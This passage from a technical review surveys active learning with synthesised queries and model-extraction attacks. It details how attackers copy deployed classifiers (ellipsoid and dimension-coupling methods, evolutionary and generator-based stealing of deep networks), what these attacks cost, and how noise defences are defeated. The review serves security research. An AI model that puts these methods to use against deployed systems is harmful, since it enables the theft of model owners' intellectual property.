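Only the improvement for handwritten digits was statistically significant. When a classifier replaced the person and answered 150 queries, the improvements were significant on all three data sets, but still small. Average accuracy across all pairs of digits rose from 98.5% to 98.9% for handwriting and from 85.2% to 87.3% for street numbers.

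Huijser and van Gemert then added random errors to the classifier's marks. The advantage over ordinary labels disappeared when the errors had a standard deviation of four images for digits and five for shoes and handbags. People's marks on the shoes and handbags varied more than that, so they would probably not help over a longer run, while the handwritten digits are a borderline case.

The comparison also counts a mark and a label together as one query, although they take more work than a label alone. Huijser and van Gemert acknowledge that their method may not save time and suggest it for annotators paid by the task rather than by the hour. They also doubt it would work well for text or speech, because people can't take in a row of documents at a glance.

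### Editing real sentences

Zarecki and Markovitch made small changes to sentences that people had already written, instead of working in the feature space. Their program replaces a noun, verb or adjective with one of the ten words closest to it in meaning and use, and discards any edit that breaks the sentence's grammatical structure. A search procedure makes about four successive edits to each sentence, choosing those that leave the current classifier least certain. Some edits change the correct label, which produces two similar sentences on opposite sides of the boundary.

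Zarecki and Markovitch cite a proof by Bary that a learner can do more than an ordinary PAC learner even if each query differs from a training example in only one feature. But small edits limit the program to sentences similar to the ones it started with, and it can't aim for a particular point on the boundary.

The program started with ten labelled sentences in each of five tests, which covered sentiment, subjectivity and hate speech. Searching for uncertain sentences worked better than making random edits or substituting synonyms, and was sometimes competitive with labelling new real sentences. A neural text generator trained on the same ten sentences produced fragments such as "x this film."

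However, the labels in these tests came from classifiers trained on the full data sets. These classifiers were 86% to 95% accurate on real sentences, but that doesn't show how accurate they were on edited ones. They also gave every sentence a label. The experiment therefore shows that the edited sentences were useful for training, but not that people could label them.

### Generating sentences for a human annotator

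Schumann and Rehbein used a human annotator. To turn points into sentences, they trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers and whose decoder turns such a list back into a sentence. They trained it on sentences of at most 15 words from film reviews. The learner started with only two labelled examples, "good movie" and "bad movie".

The annotator could skip a sentence that was neutral or made no sense, but the skipped sentence still counted towards the 500 queries that each of the six methods made per run.

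| Source of the sentence | Skipped | Median time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, single orthogonal steps | 28.1% | 1.4 seconds | 4 words |
| Generated, chain of steps | 20.9% | 1.9 seconds | 5 words |
| Nearest real sentence, single steps | 34.2% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |
| Nearest real sentence, chain of steps | 35.8% | 4.1 seconds | 10 words |
| Real sentence closest to the boundary | 39.0% | 4.2 seconds | 10 words |
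| Random real sentence | 36.8% | 4.1 seconds | 9 words |

For the same number of queries, the nearest-neighbour methods produced the classifiers with the highest F1, a score that combines the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive labels that are right. Generating sentences with single steps worked well at first but fell behind after about 200 queries. But for the same amount of annotation time, the generated sentences were clearly better. At the median speeds, annotators can label 500 single-step sentences in about 12 minutes, but only about 170 real sentences in the same time.

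Most of this saving seems to come from the generated sentences being shorter. The annotator spent 0.35 to 0.38 seconds per word on them and 0.41 to 0.46 on real ones, so a pool of short real sentences might have been nearly as fast. The annotator skipped more than a third of the random real sentences, many of them presumably because they expressed no opinion, while the decoder tended to write short, blunt verdicts such as "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess". The lower skip rate for generated sentences therefore doesn't mean that they were better English.

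Of the generated sentences that received a label, 59% of those from single steps and 49% of those from the chain were already in the pool. The decoder was also imprecise. When Schumann and Rehbein re-encoded a generated sentence, it landed at a different point from the one the learner had chosen, and training on the new point gave better results. The label therefore belongs to a point some distance from the intended one, as with a nearest neighbour. Choosing the point still helped, since sentences generated from random points produced a much worse classifier.

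Schumann, the paper's first author, was the only annotator. The experiment mixed sentences from the different methods and hid which method had produced each one, but a four-word verdict could easily have revealed its source. The difference in speed is large enough that it is probably real, but its size could vary a lot between annotators.

### Queries written by language models

Larger language models made it easier to generate readable text. In *Textual Data Augmentation for Efficient Active Learning on Tiny Datasets* (2020), Quteineh, Samothrakis and Sutcliffe used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write sentences for people to label. Their program treats writing as a tree in which each branch is a possible next word. It searches the tree for sentences that leave the classifier uncertain, using a method common in game-playing programs.

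The program measures uncertainty by entropy, scaled from 0 when the classifier is certain to 1 when it gives all classes equal probability. Quteineh and colleagues expected the sentences with the highest entropy to be meaningless, so they gave a score of zero to any sentence whose entropy exceeded a cap. With two classes and a cap of 0.9, for example, this would exclude every sentence that the classifier gives a probability between about 32% and 68% of being positive. The method keeps its sentences readable by avoiding the region closest to the boundary, where bisection would put most of its queries.

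Adding the labelled sentences to a small training set improved performance by 26% on a question-classification task and by 10% on film-review sentiment. Much of this improvement came from having more data. Compared with adding sentences that GPT-2 wrote without any search, the improvements were 3% and 5%, respectively.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) replaced the search with GPT-4, which they asked to read a person's answers so far and write an informative edge case that the person could easily judge. The cases concerned which articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a program should accept. In other versions, GPT-4 asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. The 388 participants answered questions for up to five minutes and then judged new cases, and GPT-4 tried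 to predict their judgments.

The answers to GPT-4's questions were often more informative than labels for existing examples or instructions that participants wrote themselves, and participants reported that answering took less effort. This is good evidence that people can answer synthesised questions. But the results cover all three kinds of question, so they don't show how much the edge cases contributed. GPT-4 also has no explicit boundary to measure distance from, so it has to estimate which cases are close.

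Some researchers have also replaced the human annotator with a language model. Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, survey systems in which language models write the queries, label them or do both. Model labels are far cheaper than human ones, but Xia and colleagues warn that they can be inconsistent and carry biases from the models' training data. With a model as the oracle, no person has to read the query, but the learner is then trained on the model's labels, including the wrong ones.

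### Choosing comparisons that people can answer

Readable queries can still be hard to answer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues study questions of the form "Do you prefer p or q?" in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026). They represent the items and the person's ideal item w as points in the same space, and assume that the person prefers whichever item is closer to w. Each answer then shows whether w lies on p's side or q's side of the boundary halfway between them, so the learner can narrow down w much as bisection narrows down a threshold.

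People give unreliable answers when two items are almost identical, and also when they are so different that there is little basis for comparison. A common model of these answers covers only the first case, so it treats pairs as more reliable the further apart they are. Nadagouda and colleagues instead let the noise grow with each item's squared distance from w. The probability that the person chooses p is

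Φ((‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀√(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴))),

where Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and σ₀ sets the overall level of noise.

Suppose the items lie on a line, the person's ideal is at 1 and σ₀ is 0.25. If the learner offers items at 0.1 and −0.1, the person picks the closer one 75% of the time. With items at 1 and −1 this rises to 98%, and with items at 10 and −10 it falls back to 75%.

Their method, Info-Synth, centres the pair on its current estimate of w, so that both answers are equally likely. It separates the two items along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, then searches numerically for the best distance between them. As the estimate improves, the items move closer together.

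This last step exposes a weakness in the model, which is that multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the probability unchanged. If the ideal is at 0.001 and the items are at 0.001 and −0.001, the model still predicts 98%, though a real person may be unable to tell the items apart. The formula accounts for similarity only relative to how far the items are from the ideal, so a practical system would probably also need a minimum difference between items.

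If the learner can use only existing items in its queries, replacing each synthesised item with its nearest real neighbour can produce a very different comparison. Suppose the intended query compares (0, 0) with (1, 0), which differ only in the first feature, and the nearest real items are (0.3, 0.4) and (0.7, −0.4). Each item has moved by only 0.5, but the new pair differs twice as much in the second feature as in the first. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore look for a real pair whose midpoint and difference are both close to the intended ones.

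In simulations, Info-Synth learned preferences more accurately than an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, although the earlier method was designed for a different model of noise. On recorded preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, the version for existing pairs performed about as well as evaluating every available pair, and took much less time. Info-Synth also tuned a simulated robot's controller better than random queries did. A program compared the results in that test, guessing if two were similar but answering almost perfectly if they were very different, so the test didn't check the claim that very different items are hard to compare. No person answered a synthesised query in any of these experiments.

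## 2015 to 2026: how many queries a linear classifier needs, and whether noise protects it

A deployed classifier answers queries without anyone having to read them, so an attacker can use algorithms that control exactly where each query falls. Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that any such algorithm can serve as an extraction attack. More precisely, if a learner that synthesises its queries can learn a family of classifiers to within error ε, using q queries and succeeding with probability at least 1 − δ, then there is an extraction attack on that family with the same error, number of queries and probability of success.

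To prove this, suppose the attacker runs the learner and sends its queries to the victim. The learner uses only labels, and the victim returns the same ones a cooperative teacher would, so the learner produces the same output.

Any new method for saving queries is therefore also a new attack, even if its inventors intended it for laboratory experiments. Two such methods for halfspaces appeared in 2015 and 2016. Both use on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, but only one works when some answers are wrong.

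### Shrinking the set of possible normal vectors

Suppose the victim is a halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin. The attacker then has to find only the unit normal vector w, which could be any point on the unit sphere. If the victim labels x positive, then ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ 0, which rules out half of the sphere. The vectors consistent with every answer so far form a patch of the sphere called the version space. The ideal next query would cut this patch in half, as bisection does with an interval, but in many dimensions the patch has a complicated shape and finding that query takes far too much computation.

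Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replaced the patch with an ellipsoid, which is much easier to cut in half. The ellipsoid has a centre μ and a matrix Σ that describes its shape. It agrees with a query xᵢ and its label yᵢ (+1 or −1) if

yᵢ⟨xᵢ, μ⟩ ≥ √(xᵢᵀΣxᵢ).

If xᵢ has length 1, the left side is the distance from the centre to the cut that the query makes, counted as negative if the centre is on the wrong side. The right side is how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre in the direction of xᵢ. The condition therefore keeps the whole ellipsoid on the correct side of the cut. Each round has four steps:

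1. The attacker computes the largest ellipsoid that agrees with every answer so far and whose centre has length 1. Standard software for convex optimisation can do this.
2. It considers only queries x at right angles to the centre, so that ⟨x, μ⟩ = 0. Any such query cuts the ellipsoid exactly in half, whatever the label.
3. Among these, it picks the unit vector x with the largest xᵀΣx, which cuts across the ellipsoid where it is longest.
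4. It sends x to the victim and adds the answer to the list.

A cut can halve the remaining volume without improving the estimate. Suppose the remaining patch is 0.1 long and 0.001 wide. Ten cuts that each halve the width reduce the area about a thousandfold, but the vectors at the two ends are still 0.1 apart, so the estimate may be no better. One cut across the length reduces that distance to 0.05. In a test with 25 features and a target error of 10⁻⁴, the method used less than 3% as many queries as a learner that picked random inputs at right angles to its current estimate.

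In experiments with 25, 50 and 75 features, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured a geometric error of about e^(−m/2d) after m queries, so reaching an error of ε takes about 2d·ln(1/ε) queries. They did not prove this rate. Every query lies on the boundary of the classifier whose normal vector is μ. As μ approaches w, the queries get closer to the victim's own boundary, as they do in bisection.

Real classifiers usually have an offset b as well. An attacker can handle it by adding a feature that always equals 1, with b as its weight, which gives a halfspace through the origin with d + 1 features. The method may then require the label of a vector (v, c) whose last entry isn't 1. The attacker queries v/c instead, and reverses the label if c is negative. If c is close to zero, v/c is very large, so this works only if the victim accepts extreme values.

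### Splitting the problem into planes

A single wrong answer can ruin the ellipsoid method, also called the spectral method, because the ellipsoid then excludes the true normal vector and no later answer can bring it back. Lin Chen, Hamed Hassani and Amin Karbasi found that the method failed even with small amounts of noise. They describe their alternative, dimension coupling, in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*.

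Dimension coupling starts with d perpendicular unit vectors, such as the d feature axes. The attacker picks two and queries only combinations of them. On these inputs the victim behaves like a halfspace in the plane, and the attacker can find its normal vector by bisecting an angle. Each label halves the range of possible directions, starting from the full circle, so finding the direction to within ε takes ⌈log₂(π/ε)⌉ queries, or 15 for ε = 10⁻⁴.

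The attacker then replaces the two vectors with the one it found and repeats the search with another pair. After d − 1 searches, only one vector is left, which is the estimate of w. For example, suppose w = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). A search using the first two features gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). A second search combines this vector with (0, 0, 1) and gives 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), which is w.

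To tolerate noise, the attacker keeps a probability for every direction on the circle instead of discarding half the directions after each answer. Suppose the victim returns the wrong label with a known probability ρ. The attacker chooses a query that splits the total probability equally, then multiplies the probabilities on the side consistent with the answer by 2(1 − ρ) and those on the other side by 2ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the factors are 1.8 and 0.2. A wrong answer cuts the probability of the true direction by 80%, but three correct answers then raise it to 0.2 × 1.8³ ≈ 1.17 times its original value. With ρ = 0, the factors are 2 and 0, and the method is ordinary bisection.

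Chen and colleagues proved that the whole procedure needs on the order of d(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) queries for any fixed ρ below one half. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the procedure's error was about a hundredth that of random queries and two standard active-learning methods, all using the same number of queries. It also takes much less computing time than the spectral method, which must solve an optimisation problem before every query.

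### Nine cents for 64 features

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used both methods to extract halfspaces trained on real data. The largest one classified images of digits using 64 features. The spectral method reached a geometric error of 10⁻⁴ with 900 queries, about a quarter fewer than the 1,179 that the formula 2d·ln(1/ε) predicts. Those 900 queries would have cost $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time.

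A counting argument shows there is little room for improvement. In 64 dimensions, the vectors within 10⁻⁴ of any one estimate cover about one part in 2⁸⁴¹ of the sphere. Each label is one bit, so no method can guarantee this error for every victim with fewer than about 842 queries.

Plain bisection can also locate points on the boundary to within 10⁻⁴ using close to this number of queries, but the geometric error can be larger. A flat boundary through the origin in 64 dimensions is determined by 63 other points, and 14 queries narrow a gap of 1 to less than 10⁻⁴, so locating all 63 takes 882 queries. Geometric error measures the direction of the whole boundary, which depends on all of these points. Even if the points are about 1 apart in directions at right angles to each other, the error in the normal vector can be about eight times (√63) the error in a single point. It can be far larger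 if the points are close together.

Chen and colleagues proved that if each search in dimension coupling has an error of at most ε, the final error is at most 5ε(d − 1), where d is the number of features. For 64 features, the limit is 315ε. To guarantee a final error of at most 10⁻⁴ without noise, each of the 63 searches would need 24 queries, for a total of 1,512. This is a worst-case figure, and the errors probably add up to much less in practice.

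These experiments stopped when the error reached its target, but a real attacker doesn't know the error. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping the spectral method once its estimate had barely changed over 20 rounds. On the digits, the method then stopped after 503 queries with an error of 0.0073, whereas it needed 700 queries to reach 0.001. This stopping rule didn't work for dimension coupling, whose estimate changes a lot from one round to the next. An attacker could instead fix the number of queries in advance, since the formulas predict fairly well how many are needed.

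Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared dimension coupling with Lowd and Meek's line searches, which measure each weight separately. They report the number of queries for the line searches and the ratio between the two methods. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

| Data | Queries, line searches | Geometric error, line searches | Approximate queries for an error of 0.01, dimension coupling |
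|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 189 | 0.071 | 113 |
| Breast cancer | 940 | 0.162 | 295 |
| Digits | 1,879 | 0.665 | 717 |

An error of 0.665 means the estimated boundary is tilted by about 39 degrees, so the line searches failed on the digits despite using more than twice as many queries. Small weights are a likely reason, because line searches have trouble measuring them and some pixels in digit images are almost always blank. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to Lowd and Meek, whose method wasn't designed to minimise geometric error.

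### Random errors in every answer

If exact answers make extraction this cheap, an owner might try giving some wrong ones. The simplest version reverses each label with a fixed probability ρ, whatever the input. An attacker can respond as Sakakibara proposed, by repeating each query and taking the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that if the learner needs q queries without noise, then

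(8/(1 − 2ρ)²) · q · ln(q/δ)

queries are enough with noise, at the cost of raising the probability of failure from δ to 2δ. The result covers any defence that answers each query independently and whose error rate stays below ρ < ½ for every input.

With ρ = 0.4, q = 900 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a loose upper bound of about 1,960 repeats of each query, or 1.8 million queries in total. A tighter analysis by Chen and colleagues reduces this to 490 repeats, or 441,000 queries. Dimension coupling needed only 36,546 queries, or $3.65, to extract the digit classifier with the same noise and an error of 10⁻⁴. Majority voting uses more queries because the attacker has to be nearly certain of each answer before moving on, whereas dimension coupling carries the uncertainty forward and resolves it with later queries.

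Information theory suggests that no attack could do much better. A label that is wrong 40% of the time carries 0.029 bits of information about the true one. At that rate, the attacker needs about 29,000 queries to collect the required 842 bits.

The noise therefore raised the cost of extraction about fortyfold, from nine cents to a few dollars. It would harm honest users far more than attackers, because two in every five of their answers would be wrong. Honest users could repeat their queries too, but they would need around 130 repeats to get a single label that is 99% reliable. Reducing the noise would help them, but it would also make extraction cheaper.

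### Errors only near the boundary

Attackers send most of their queries close to the boundary, while most ordinary inputs are presumably further away, so a defence that adds noise only near the boundary should hurt attackers more than users. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed a defence like this in 2014, a year before they published the spectral method. Their server learns a distribution of accurate halfspaces instead of a single one. For each query, it draws a new normal vector from this distribution and answers with the resulting label.

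Suppose the drawn vectors vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, and all inputs have length 1. An input 0.3 from the average classifier's boundary gets the less common label 0.1% of the time. This rises to 16% at a distance of 0.1 and 46% at 0.01. The most common answer is still the average classifier's label, so a majority vote over repeated queries can recover it in principle. But every tenfold reduction in distance requires about 100 times as many repeats, which cancels the advantage of bisection.

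According to Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the defence caused no notable loss of accuracy and typically increased the attacker's error about tenfold on 15 data sets. In their own tests, dimension coupling synthesised inputs so close to the boundary that about half of the answers were wrong, and neither it nor majority voting could recover the classifier.

They then defeated the defence with a much simpler attack. The attacker draws random inputs x₁, …, x_m of length 1, gets their labels y₁, …, y_m and averages yᵢxᵢ. Multiplying by the label reverses the inputs labelled negative, so that the vectors mostly point to the positive side. Their components at right angles to the average normal vector tend to cancel out, while those along it add up, so the average points roughly in the direction of that normal vector. With 64 features, a random input is typically about 0.125 from the boundary, where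 only about 11% of the labels in the example above are wrong.

Learning theorists call this passive learning, because no query depends on earlier answers. It needed up to 10,000 queries for a geometric error of about 0.1, which would cost $1, and around ten million for 0.001, which would cost $1,000. Without the defence, the spectral method reached 0.001 on the digits for seven cents. The defence is therefore quite effective against someone who needs the exact weights, but it does little to stop someone who wants a free substitute, since a copy with an error of 0.1 disagrees with the victim on only about 3% of inputs if the inputs are spread evenly in every direction.

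Redrawing the classifier for every query can also give an honest user two different answers to the same borderline case. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by storing each answer and returning it whenever someone repeats the query. Its defence, a "boundary differentially private layer" between the classifier and its users, adds noise only to answers for queries within a chosen distance Δ of the boundary.

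The layer needs a way to tell whether an input is in this zone, because most classifiers have no simple formula for the distance to their boundary. It raises and lowers each feature by Δ, one at a time, and checks whether the label changes. If any of these 2d changes gives a different label, the boundary must be less than Δ away. The layer then keeps the true label with probability

½ + √(e^(2η) − 1)/(2 + 2e^η),

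where a smaller η gives more privacy. For η = 0.01, it keeps the label 53.5% of the time and reverses it 46.5% of the time. Someone who sees the answers to two queries in the zone then learns almost nothing about whether their true labels are the same, since the odds stay between about 0.99 and 1.01 to one.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on mushroom and income data, with logistic regression and a small neural network as the models under attack. The attacker used line searches to choose up to 20,000 queries. The layer reduced agreement on inputs near the boundary by up to 12%. Flipping labels at random across all inputs, with the noise set to give the same overall agreement, was 5 to 7 percentage points less effective near the boundary.

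More than 80% of answers were unchanged in every case except logistic regression on incomes, and more than 90% were unchanged in most cases. Accuracy probably fell by less than these figures suggest, because classifiers make many of their own mistakes near the boundary. But a user with a borderline case gets an almost random answer. The owner also has to run the classifier up to 2d extra times per query, or 226 for the mushroom data.

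Zheng and colleagues claim that the attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone no matter how many queries it sends. This seems too strong, because the guarantee covers pairs of answers, not thousands of them combined. Storing answers prevents exact repeats, but an attacker can change an input very slightly and get a fresh random answer with the same true label. The error rate is still below one half, so a majority vote over these answers should eventually recover the true label. For the digit classifier with 900 original queries, the formula above gives about 14 million queries, or $1,400. Agreement did level off in their experiments, but the line search they used isn't designed to handle wrong answers, so this is weak evidence about attacks designed to handle them.

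### If the attacker can't synthesise inputs

Instead of adding noise, an owner could refuse to answer queries that don't look like real data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a statistical test to compare synthesised queries with real inputs, and found a clear difference for both methods on all three data sets. However, the test compares the averages of two groups, so it shows that an owner could recognise a large batch of synthesised queries, but not whether an owner could recognise a single one. The researchers also point out that honest users sometimes submit unusual inputs, which a filter would reject.

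If such a filter worked, it could force the attacker to make far more queries than noise does. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that must find how an unknown halfspace labels n given points. With d features, the learner needs roughly d·log n queries if it can synthesise other points, but may need on the order of n if it can query only the given ones. This is because a halfspace can separate a single point from all the others, as in Dasgupta's example of the thin slice of a circle. For a million points with 100 features, ignoring constants, the learner would need about 2,000 queries with synthesis and up to a million without it.

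Black and colleagues show that a learner without synthesis needs far fewer queries if it knows something about the boundary's orientation. If the normal vector is one of D known possibilities, the learner needs on the order of D + log n queries. Each possible vector puts the points in a different order, and the labels change only once along the correct order. The learner effectively runs a binary search on all the orders in parallel.

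This applies to decision stumps, which compare a single feature with a threshold. With 100 features and a million points, the learner needs about 120 queries, again ignoring constants, while a separate binary search for each feature would take about 2,000. A filter that blocks synthesised inputs would therefore do little to protect a classifier this simple.

The worst case for a general halfspace depends on an awkward arrangement of points, but synthesis can also help with ordinary random data. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2024) assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that the rarer class makes up a fraction p of them. If the two classes are equally common because the boundary passes through the origin, a pool-based learner needs only about d·log(1/ε) labels. If one class is rare, it needs about d/p labels, up to logarithmic factors,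 just to get its error below p/2, unless the size of its pool grows exponentially with a power of d.

This happens because random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Finding one member of the rare class takes about 1/p labels and gives very little information about where in the pool to find the next. The learner needs roughly d such members before their average points clearly towards the rare class.

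With synthesis, one example of the rare class is enough. The learner queries random points around it, which usually include members of both classes, and averages them according to their labels, much as in the attack on the redrawn classifier. This gives a rough normal vector, which the learner improves with further queries near the boundary. The total is about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d·polylog(1/ε) queries, where polylog means some power of the logarithm. With 100 features and a rare class of one in a thousand, finding the first example takes about 1,000 queries, and the number of further queries doesn't include a factor of 1/p. With a pool, d/p is 100,000.

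The method still works if some labels don't fit any halfspace, although its error can then be a constant multiple of the best halfspace's error, plus ε. This tolerance helps an attacker whose victim has a slightly curved boundary, and it is also the reason for the 1/p term. If every label fits a halfspace, a learner can find the rare class quickly by querying points far outside the data, as with Dasgupta's circle. A learner that tolerates wrong labels can't rely on those points, because real inputs almost never occur that far out, so all the labels there could be wrong without noticeably changing the overall error rate.

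An attacker can often skip this search. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that if the learner can obtain a few random examples of the rare class from existing data, it needs only d·polylog(1/ε) queries. For instance, someone attacking a fraud detector may already have some known cases of fraud.

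## 2017 to 2026: training a copy of a deep network on boundary samples

Extracting a halfspace takes few queries because one normal vector describes the whole boundary, but a deep network's boundary has no single orientation. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) show in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the boundary of a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, consists of flat pieces that meet at angles. An attacker could in principle find the orientation of each piece by bisection, using about 13 queries per feature. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so a single piece would take about 40,000 queries. A victim with 100 classes may also have 4,950 boundaries, one for each pair of classes.

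Copying a curved boundary takes many queries, even if the attacker gets much more than a label from each one. Dissanayake and Dutta prove a bound on the copy's error when every query returns the nearest boundary point, which also reveals the boundary's orientation there. For a victim with d features and one smooth, convex class, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)) after n random queries. Halving it takes twice as many queries with 3 features, 32 times as many with 11, and about 10¹⁵ times as many with 101.

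This bound counts errors over all possible inputs, nearly all of which look like static if the inputs are images. A copy that only has to handle photographs can be wrong on almost all other inputs. Attackers have therefore mostly stopped trying to trace the whole boundary and instead train a network on labelled samples. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues did this with synthetic queries in 2017. Several later attacks use a generator, as Zhu and Bento did, but train it to produce images on which the copy and the victim disagree. Training the generator requires knowing how the victim's output responds to small changes in an image. Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) explain in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* that early versions estimated this by querying the victim, so the attacks needed a very large number of queries.

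### An evolutionary search for uncertain images

Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, do without a generator. Their attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim a population of random noise images and receives a probability for every class.
2. It keeps the images whose highest probability is lowest, since these are closest to a boundary.
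3. It makes a new population by adding random noise to the images it kept. The noise in each pixel is at most a tenth of the range that the pixel covers in the current population.
4. It repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds, then trains the copy on every image it has queried.

If the victim gives an image a 50% probability for each of two classes, the image lies on the boundary between them. The search can reduce the highest probability further by moving along that boundary until a third class is equally likely, at 33% each. The population therefore spreads along the boundaries towards places where several classes meet, much as orthogonal steps move along a single boundary. But the method needs the victim's probabilities, because with only hard labels the attacker could not tell which images to keep.

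Biton Dor and Mirsky tested the attack on three victim models. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they used 20,000 images per round, kept 6,000 and ran 40 rounds. The strongest competing attack was Black-Box Ripper, which uses a generator and searches for images that the victim model classifies with high confidence.

| Images | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Queries | Black-Box Ripper's accuracy | Black-Box Ripper's queries |
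|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93.1% | 86.3% | 620,000 | 83% | 410 million |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.5% | 74.6% | 820,000 | 71% | 604 million |
| Ten monkey species | 90% | 73.5% | 1.41 million | 63% | 86 million |

They didn't report how often the copy agreed with the victim. On CIFAR-10, the two models' accuracies imply agreement between 57% and 92%, depending on how often the copy repeats the victim's mistakes. Their evidence on fidelity is indirect. They altered images slightly so that the copy misclassified them, and found that the victim also misclassified 82% of these images, compared with 60% for Black-Box Ripper.

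It is less clear how much targeting the boundary contributed. When Biton Dor and Mirsky reversed the search to keep the images with the highest confidence, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 73.9% on clothing images, but by only one point, to 73.7%, on CIFAR-10. The reversed search still beat Black-Box Ripper on CIFAR-10 with less than a 700th of the queries, so most of the reduction in queries on that dataset seems to come from the evolutionary search rather than from targeting the boundary.

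### Aiming at the copy's own boundary

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only hard labels. Like adaptive retraining, it looks for the copy's boundary instead of the victim's. Where the copy's boundary is wrong, the two models disagree in the region between their boundaries, and images near the copy's boundary have a good chance of falling into this region.

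Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker assigns a class to each image in a batch and trains the generator to reduce the loss L_clf + α·L_harm + β·L_div.
2. It sends the generated images to the victim and stores them with the labels it gets back.
3. It trains the copy on all the stored images, giving five times the weight to those that the copy gets wrong.
4. If the copy already agrees with the victim about an image, the attacker flips or rotates the image and trains on the result with the same label. This uses no further queries.

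L_clf pulls each image towards its assigned class. L_harm is the variance of the probabilities the copy assigns to the classes. With ten classes, it is 0.09 if one class gets all the probability, 0.04 if two classes split it evenly, and 0 if all ten get equal shares. On its own, L_harm would push every image to the point where all the classes meet. L_div counteracts this by rewarding differences between the images.

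The victim networks had 34 layers and the copies had 18. Pei and colleagues appear to measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement. The approximate agreement below is calculated from kappa, assuming that all classes are equally common.

| Images | Queries | Copy's accuracy | Approximate agreement | Best rival's accuracy | Rival's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 80.2% | 80% | 64.4% | 20,000 |
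| Clothing | 5,000 | 55.0% | 56% | 47.0% | 20,000 |
| Street numbers | 30,000 | 66.6% | 66% | 60.7% | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 43.9% | 46% | 39.5% | 50,000 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 200,000 | 22.3% | 24% | 20.2% | 2 million |

The method also worked on a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure, where it matched with 20,000 queries what a competing method achieved with 100,000. One of the weaker baselines, a 2024 attack by Yuan and colleagues, also targets the boundary. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes it as generating uncertain examples near the boundary and reusing them to save queries. In Pei and colleagues' tests, it reached only 34.8% on CIFAR-10 after a million queries.

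These are large reductions in queries, but the copies are poor. A copy that misreads one digit in five would be little use as a free substitute. Moshruba and Parsa's copy agreed with its victim on 96.1% of digits, but it used about 20 times as many queries.

Pei and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-10. The copy reached 40.8% accuracy with only the diversity term and 23.1% with only the harmony term, which keeps images near the boundary. Using both terms gave 38.8%, and the harmony term helped only when the attacker also used flipped and rotated images. Spreading the samples out therefore mattered more than getting close to the boundary. Schumann and Rehbein's chain of orthogonal steps probably did badly for the same reason.

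### Copies in 2025 and 2026

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation* used 0.6 queries for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the evolutionary search used about 16. Both numbers are low for attacks without real data. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model-stealing experiments, finds that such attacks often make millions of queries, or at least 100 per training image. Most experiments in the review used fewer than 50,000 queries in total, usually because the attacker had real images to send.

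Attackers without real data also can't test the copy on real photographs, so they can't tell when to stop or which version to keep. When Nguyen and colleagues ran DisGUIDE, a leading hard-label attack, on CIFAR-10, the copy's accuracy was 51% after 7.4 million queries and 74% after 8.8 million. The accuracy swings because the generator keeps changing, so the copy trains on a different kind of image in each round.

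Their own attack, MetaDFME, trains several copies, along with a generator to produce images on which they disagree. This resembles query by committee, except that the attacker generates the inputs. To reduce the swings, the generator adapts to the current copies for a few steps, produces a batch, and moves only part of the way from its old weights to the adapted ones. The copies also keep training on earlier images. Nguyen and colleagues report a much steadier copy, with accuracy up to 10.3% higher than the previous best method's under the same conditions.

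Results from different papers are hard to compare. Nguyen and colleagues saw DisGUIDE reach 74% on CIFAR-10, while Biton Dor and Mirsky, using a different victim model, measured only 36%. That gap is much bigger than most of the improvements claimed for new attacks.

An untrained generator also wastes its early queries on noise. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) shows that when data are scarce, two such generators end up producing similar noisy patterns, and copies trained on their output do little better than guessing. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) avoid this by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator that is already trained. They search its input space for images that leave the victim uncertain, then query a set of similar images around each one. With 2,000 queries, the copy agreed with a street-number classifier on 52.1% of images, over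 16% better than attacks that train their own generator.

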